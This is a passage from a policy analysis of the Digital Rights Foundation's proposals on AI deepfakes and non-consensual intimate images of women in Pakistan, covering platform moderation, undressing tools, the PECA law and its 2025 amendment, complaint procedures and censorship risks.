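The case for a wider rule rests on the harm such pictures cause. At DRF's helpline, image-based abuse is more than twice as common as NCII. The Board's 2024 decision mentions an 18-year-old in the Kohistan region whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral. Experts told the Board in 2026 that in some conservative communities a fake of a fully clothed woman with men could lead to forced marriage or violence. DRF also relays a helpline caller's story about deepfakes of Pakistani actors kissing. One actor's brother reportedly said he knew the pictures were fake but would kill her if anyone else saw them. If this second-hand account is accurate, a label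 reading "made with AI" would not have protected her.

Sajjad's essay describes men on X replying to women's photographs with AI-altered versions, some that undress the women and others that cover them up "modestly". In both cases, a stranger has altered a woman's body in an image to tell her how she ought to look. Only a rule based on consent would treat the two alike, because a nudity rule could not catch the images that add clothing.

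Such a rule could also cover legitimate speech. Suppose a cartoonist uses AI to show two rival party leaders, a man and a woman, in a loving embrace to mock their new coalition. This is an old kind of political joke, but the woman did not consent to the image, and some viewers will take it as a slur on her morals. If both leaders were men, nobody would think of removing it. A rule meant to protect women could therefore make women politicians harder to satirise than men, and officials could use it to have pictures removed that merely embarrass them.

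DRF's 2026 submission has no good answer to this. It says that arguments about artistic and free expression "lose much of their relevance" when a woman's life is in danger. That is reasonable for the actor and her brother, but it gives a moderator no way to recognise the cartoon. WITNESS comes closer in its comment to the Oversight Board on *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), which separates satire that does not sexualise an identifiable person from impersonation that does. That distinction is clear enough for a nude but helps little with a hug, because people disagree about whether a hug is sexual.

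Moderators could instead look at whether a post presents the picture as real. PakVocals called its video of Shah "leaked", so that test would catch it but allow an obvious cartoon. However, it would not help the actor, whose brother was not deceived.

DRF's proposed presumption of non-consent covers only private individuals, which removes much of the danger to satire, since satire is mostly about public figures. It would also give less protection to public figures such as Majeed and Azma Bukhari, and in 2024 DRF had asked Meta to treat public and private people alike. The Board considered a general presumption of non-consent that year and rejected it because it would have removed too much permissible content and Meta's automated tools could not have applied it. A narrower version, applied by human reviewers who read the caption and know the country, seems defensible. But it would be slow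 and expensive, and companies that close unread reports after 48 hours have shown little willingness to do that kind of review.

### Tools that undress women

DRF's clearest statement on AI undressing tools is the passage on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in the February 2026 submission. Users had told Grok to remove clothing from women's photographs or put the women in lingerie. DRF blames lax control of prompts for the misuse of pictures of "hundreds of thousands" of women on X, but doesn't show how it reached that number.

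The submission's recommendations, however, mostly concern what a platform should do once an image is online. This suits a case about Meta's moderation but leaves open what DRF would require of the company that makes the tool. WITNESS, by contrast, argues that the harm occurs as soon as the system produces the image, and it wants safeguards that stop a model from sexualising identifiable people at all. The European Union has since agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content.

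Meta says it has updated its policy to explain how it removes "nudify" apps. But the Board cites a 2025 report by the non-profit AI Forensics, which found that Meta had approved more than 3,000 pornographic advertisements in the previous year, some with AI-generated material.

### Language, channels and data

DRF's remaining demands concern how companies apply their existing rules, which its election study found comprehensive as written. It wants moderation software trained on regional languages and local forms of abuse. Software that misses an insult in one post may remove harmless speech in another, so DRF presents this training as a way to reduce both errors. Meta has announced plans to use more advanced AI for enforcement, which it says can work in any language and learn slang and the local meanings of emojis. This is close to what DRF has asked for, since an emoji can turn an ordinary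 photograph into an accusation. The Board welcomed the plan but wants independent oversight of it.

In 2024 DRF asked Meta to give more weight to cases from countries where the danger is greater. In 2026 it opposed region-specific rules for AI-generated NCII, because families had killed Pakistani women who lived in Italy and Britain, in some cases after forcing them back to Pakistan. The two positions are compatible if the same rule applies everywhere and reviewers know what harm a given picture could bring to the woman in it.

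It also asks platforms to rely less on automated replies and to keep their priority channels stable, because companies sometimes remove them in a reorganisation. Meta says it accepts reports from trusted partners as evidence of non-consent. It also supports StopNCII.org, where an adult can create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image, real or AI-made, so that participating platforms can detect copies. A woman can use this only if she has the image, and a man who has only threatened her may never have sent it to her. At the time of the Board's 2026 decision, only residents of Texas and Florida could use Meta's specialised form for reporting deepfake intimate imagery.

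Finally, DRF wants each company to publish figures for each country on how much abuse people report, how long the company takes to respond, and what happens to requests from civil society and governments. If YouTube published its refusals in Pakistan with the reasons, outsiders could see whether it is ignoring its own rules, as DRF believes, or whether DRF is asking it to remove content that those rules allow.

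## What DRF asks of the state, and why it warns against censorship

When a platform refuses to remove a fake nude, the woman it depicts can still go to the state, because sharing such a picture to harm someone is already a crime in Pakistan. DRF wants the authorities to enforce that law properly and parliament to repeal the parts of it that punish legitimate speech.

### The offences that can reach a deepfake

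The law is the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act 2016, or PECA. According to a provincial government page, KPCERC's *Offences against Modesty of a Natural Person and Minor*, section 21 punishes anyone who shares material that "superimposes a photograph of the face of a natural person" over a sexually explicit image or video. The sharer must intend to harm the person or their reputation, take revenge, blackmail or create hatred. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of 5 million rupees (about 18,000 dollars), or both. The maximum prison term rises to seven years if the victim is a minor. Intimidating someone with a sexually explicit image is also an offence.

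A defence lawyer could argue that the wording does not cover some cases. The offence applies to someone who "intentionally and publicly exhibits or displays or transmits" the material, and a message to one brother on WhatsApp is arguably not public. An AI tool that generates a whole new picture also may not "superimpose a photograph".

A faked hug is not sexually explicit, so section 21 does not cover it. But Arab News reported that PECA's cyberstalking provision forbids sharing photos or videos without consent "in a manner that harms a person". That could cover a faked hug. Farieha Aziz, co-founder of the digital rights group Bolo Bhi, told Index on Censorship that PECA does deal with morphed pictures. Aziz thought the problem was the low priority the FIA gave such cases.

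### What the January 2025 amendment added

The *Prevention of Electronic Crimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) adds a false-information offence, section 26A. It applies to anyone who intentionally spreads information that they know or have reason to believe is false, and that is likely to cause "fear, panic or disorder or unrest" in the general public or society. Offenders face up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 2 million rupees, or both. The offence does little for a woman shown in a deepfake, because a fake nude can ruin her life without causing public panic. It applies much more easily to a disputed report of vote-rigging.

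The amendment also provides for a regulator, the Social Media Protection and Regulatory Authority. It can order platforms to remove obscene or fake material, but also anything "against the ideology of Pakistan" or any "aspersions" against a person, including judges, members of parliament and the armed forces. If a platform doesn't comply with the law, the regulator can block all or part of the platform until it does.

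One of these powers could help women a great deal. Anyone "aggrieved by fake and false information" can apply to the regulator, which must issue an order within 24 hours, faster than Instagram typically answers DRF. But a minister who dislikes a news report can use the same procedure.

The regulator would be poorly placed to resist that minister. The federal government appoints six of its nine members, and the other three are senior officials. The government can also give it binding directions on policy, and the government's decision on what counts as policy is final. Appeals go to a tribunal that the government appoints, and from there to the Supreme Court. *Emerging Technologies in Pakistan*, a DRF policy paper (Khan, 2025), reported that the existing telecommunications regulator was still blocking and removing content in December 2025.

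The amendment also created the NCCIA, which took over the staff and open cases of the FIA's cybercrime wing. At least at first, a woman who complained to the new agency was likely to deal with the same investigators.

### Filing a complaint

A woman can begin a complaint on the NCCIA's online portal. Sarwar and colleagues report that the portal often fails to respond, and that when it does, she must visit an office in person to verify her complaint. The agency has offices in only 15 cities. Hyra Basit of DRF described the same obstacle in 2024, when the FIA handled these cases. She said a woman had to pay for the journey, perhaps find somewhere to stay, and give her family an excuse for going, and that some families would not let her leave the house even if the office were in her own city.

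In 2025, DRF referred about 2,040 of its 2,586 cyber harassment cases (79 percent) to the NCCIA. Its legal team assisted 68 people that year and made 30 visits to courts and NCCIA offices, so nearly all the others had no DRF lawyer. Many of the people referred probably never filed a complaint. Of 39 helpline users who answered a DRF survey, 15 chose legal action and 18 did not, though the group was small and included ten journalists, which makes it a poor guide to callers in general.

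In 2025, 892 of the helpline's 3,012 new cases (about 30 percent) came from cities without an NCCIA office. Sarwar and colleagues also state that only 51 percent of the harassment cases came from cities with an office, but this conflicts with their own city-by-city figures, which put 1,942 of the new cases there. Even if those included all 426 cases that weren't harassment, the remaining 1,516 would be 59 percent of the harassment cases. Distance is an obstacle, but it affects a smaller share of DRF's callers than the 51 percent figure implies.

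Women who do reach an office may wait a long time. One woman, whose blackmailer had posted her pictures when she stopped paying, told DRF that the NCCIA gave her a date 15 days away and said a follow-up would take 15 more. She spent whole days waiting, only to hear that the officers were on leave. Other people there said they had been coming for two years. The blackmailer deleted the pictures after her lawyer contacted him directly and threatened legal action, but he went on threatening her.

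The agency does sometimes act. In another case in the same report, it seized a suspect's phone for forensic analysis and froze his bank account after a Pakistani woman in Britain complained. Global Voices' *Woman journalist victim in Pakistan takes action against online harassment* (2026) describes public praise for the NCCIA after it took up a journalist's complaint about abusive comments on her photographs and clothing. These accounts don't show how often investigators act for a woman without a lawyer or a public profile.

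### Did the FIA investigate only 12 deepfake complaints?

Khurshid writes that the FIA received 1,200 complaints about deepfakes in 2023 and investigated only 12. The source, Dawn's *Rights*, a March 2024 article by the journalist Kinza Shakeel, instead reports that the FIA registered 1,180 complaints about deepfakes and NCII together, so an unknown number concerned real pictures. Twelve complainants went on to a First Information Report (FIR), which formally opens a criminal case, and seven of those cases ended in convictions.

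The FIA may therefore have investigated many more than 12. According to Dawn, most women stop once the agency has identified the man, because they mainly want the pictures gone and fear that a trial would expose them to their families. DRF said the matter counts as settled if the man apologises in front of FIA staff and promises not to do it again.

The FIA blamed the low number of convictions on weak evidence and on victims who compromise with their abusers. But Khurshid cites first-hand accounts of the agency pressing victims to pardon the perpetrators, and a woman who gives in to that pressure has not freely chosen to drop her case.

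The corrected figures are still bad, with about one complaint in a hundred leading to an FIR. Nearly all the failures happen before a criminal case begins. Seven convictions from 12 cases is a fairly good result, though the 12 were probably among the strongest. Longer sentences would not have affected the men accused in the other 1,168 complaints, except perhaps by deterring a few of them.

### The argument against censorship

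DRF objects first to how broad the state's powers are. Khan argues that PECA's criteria for removing content are vague, and blocking a platform goes further, since it silences everyone who uses it. The authorities blocked X after the February 2024 election, while allegations of vote tampering were spreading on it, and the ban was still in force that December. Nighat Dad told AFP that blocking sites was only "a quick solution for the government" and violated the rights to free expression and access to information.

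Khurshid writes that the government has used PECA to detain journalists for criticising it and the military. These detentions also make the law less able to protect women, because women who distrust it won't use it. Benazir Shah, for example, decided not to pursue a case over a deepfake of her.

Blocking can also cut women off from help. Most of the helpline's callers learn about it on social media, and 171 of the 2025 cases reached DRF through social media chat. A woman who obeys a ban also can't easily check what people are posting about her on the blocked site.

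Meanwhile, the man who made the fake is free to post it on another site, though he may not need to. The ban on the whole of X did not protect two women politicians from abuse there. It was in force in July 2024, when one post on X about the supposed Azma Bukhari video got more than half a million views, and in September, when a user posted the faked embrace of Meena Majeed there. Some of the viewers were probably abroad, and others presumably got around the block.

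This is a strong case against blocking platforms, but a weaker one against ordering the removal of a particular picture. DRF regularly asks companies to remove pictures, so its objection is to who makes the decision and under what rule. Khan wants the authorities to give reasons whenever an automated system blocks or removes something, and an independent court to review these decisions. The paper also recommends that parliament repeal every PECA provision that criminalises legitimate speech, and refers readers to an earlier DRF report, *Bytes Behind Bars*, for recommendations on protecting free expression.

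### What cases followed the amendment

If DRF is right about the 2025 amendment, we would expect prosecutors to use it mostly against speech and seldom against deepfakes. Nasir reports this pattern in *Deepfakes and Digital Identity*, a note in a law journal at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, writing that most cases since the amendment have concerned misleading information and hate content, so the law works more like a tool for regulating speech.

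However, Nasir cites only three news reports, too few to establish what most cases were about. The headline of one is about police in Punjab filing three cases over deepfakes.

Digital Rights Foundation's *187 Cases Registered Under Amended PECA to Curb Digital Misinformation* reports that interior minister Mohsin Naqvi told the National Assembly that the authorities had registered 187 cases under the amended law for intentionally spreading false information. The total shows that the authorities are using the new offence, but it doesn't distinguish people who fabricated events from reporters who angered the military. A breakdown of the cases by content and type of defendant would be a far better test of DRF's claim.

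### The case for a stronger law

In late 2024 Azma Bukhari, who was then pursuing her own case in the Lahore High Court, called for a stronger PECA and better investigators. "The capacity building of our cybercrime unit is very, very important," she told AFP. DRF agrees with her on the need for better investigators.

The government presented the amendment as a way to prevent cybercrime and control misuse of social media, according to The News' *Amended PECA bill proposes 3-year jail, Rs2m fine over fake news*. Amnesty International and the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan condemned it for giving the authorities excessive power, Dawn reported, and opponents challenged it in the Lahore High Court.

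DRF's own difficulties with YouTube and Meta partly support the government's case, though. A removal order is little more than a request if the state can't penalize the company that receives it. Opponents of the new regulator still need to explain what would make a foreign platform obey a Pakistani court.

Nasir also wants a stricter law, but one modelled on a Danish proposal from June 2025. The proposal would give people a right over their own face, body and voice, similar to copyright, so they could demand the removal of a realistic AI imitation without a criminal trial. It would cover every type of deepfake, including a faked hug. Satire and parody would be exempt unless they amounted to harmful misinformation. The protection would last for 50 years after death, which could help the family of a murdered woman.

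A right like this suits the many women who care more about getting a picture removed than about sending someone to prison. But Nasir would also add prison terms, along with strict penalties for platforms that ignore orders or refuse to open a local office. Khan says Pakistan has already tried to make social media companies register in the country and largely failed. If a company with no staff or assets there ignores a fine, the government is likely to resort to blocking it, which would raise DRF's objection again.

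### DRF's own calls for more law

Some of DRF's own publications seem to conflict with its warnings against censorship. In its magazine, Khurshid calls "effective and powerful legislation" the only way for victims of disinformation campaigns to get justice, though the same article describes PECA as a weapon against journalists. Sajjad, also writing in the magazine, says that "governments must regulate AI". These are signed essays and may not reflect DRF's policy, but they make it reasonable to ask whether the organisation wants more law or less.

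DRF can consistently ask for better enforcement of section 21 and repeal of section 26A if the two have different targets. Section 21 requires an identifiable person whom someone set out to harm, while section 26A requires only false information and likely public unrest. Khan takes a broadly similar position, asking the state to build protection against AI-driven harassment into PECA through its rules or instructions to investigators, without creating a new crime. Khurshid's "only way" goes too far, given how few complaints reach an FIR under existing offences. Sajjad is closer to right in calling a strong legal framework "meaningless if women cannot safely access it".

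The call to regulate AI is harder to reconcile with the warning against censorship. Khan held focus groups with 79 journalists, students and media workers, several of whom feared that any AI law would become another means of censorship. A woman journalist from Gilgit-Baltistan said the police were reluctant to pursue AI-generated content of women "unless the person is important", but she also knew that the authorities misuse such laws against speech.

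Khan proposes pausing high-risk technologies until safeguards exist, and the paper lists real-time facial recognition, predictive policing, mass surveillance and content filtering. It does not list apps that digitally undress women, which is an odd omission. A ban on selling these apps would not punish anyone for an opinion, so DRF could support it without weakening its case against censorship.

### What DRF proposes instead

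Khan proposes five broad principles for governing new technology: solidarity, slowness, participation, intersectionality and human rights. Under them, the state would need an independent human rights assessment before using AI in policing, for example, and new "AI People's Councils" would have binding powers over high-risk uses. The idea for the councils comes from the writer Dan McQuillan, who describes them as "self-constituting". Khan doesn't explain why a body that appoints itself should have a veto over an elected government.

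DRF criticised the National AI Policy, which the cabinet approved in July 2025, for the lack of consultation and of strong privacy rules. Khan adds that the policy relies on ethics where binding safeguards are needed and has no gender-sensitive provisions. Nasir, who wants a much tougher law than DRF does, also finds that the policy fails to define deepfakes or set standards of evidence for digital offences. DRF had also complained that a separate AI bill from 2024, still a draft when Khan wrote, did not deal with the risks of synthetic content.

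DRF's proposals for the NCCIA matter much more than any of this to a woman whose brother has a fake nude of her on his phone. Sarwar and colleagues call for better forensic laboratories, more female officers, continuing technical training and a special unit for online gender-based violence. They want the agency to set deadlines for its replies and let complainants follow their cases online.

They also want the portal to verify a complainant's identity remotely. This may be the most useful single change, since it would help women who live far from an office and women whose families won't let them go out. The agency would still know who was complaining, which matters because a complaint can lead to an arrest. Some women would still have to travel if investigators needed to examine their phones.

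DRF says recent changes to PECA let local police handle cybercrime where the NCCIA has no office, and it wants each police department to have an officer trained to handle these cases. But the January 2025 text reserves investigation for authorised NCCIA officers and lets other forces take part only through joint teams, so local stations' powers need clarifying. Reporting to a station near home can also be risky for a woman because the officer may know her father.

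DRF therefore wants the whole system to be built on confidentiality. PECA's rules already protect women's privacy in harassment cases, but Sarwar and colleagues consider the rules inadequately applied. A woman journalist told DRF she had obtained data showing privacy breaches affecting several women who had complained under sections 20 and 21 of PECA. DRF has not published that data, but even a rumour of a leak could stop a frightened woman from filing a complaint.

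For deepfakes, this is also the best argument for the data protection law that DRF has long demanded and successive governments have failed to pass. If the law bound the NCCIA too, under independent oversight, a woman could give the agency the fake, her phone number and her address with less fear of where they might end up. The law would do little, though, to stop a former partner who already has her photograph.
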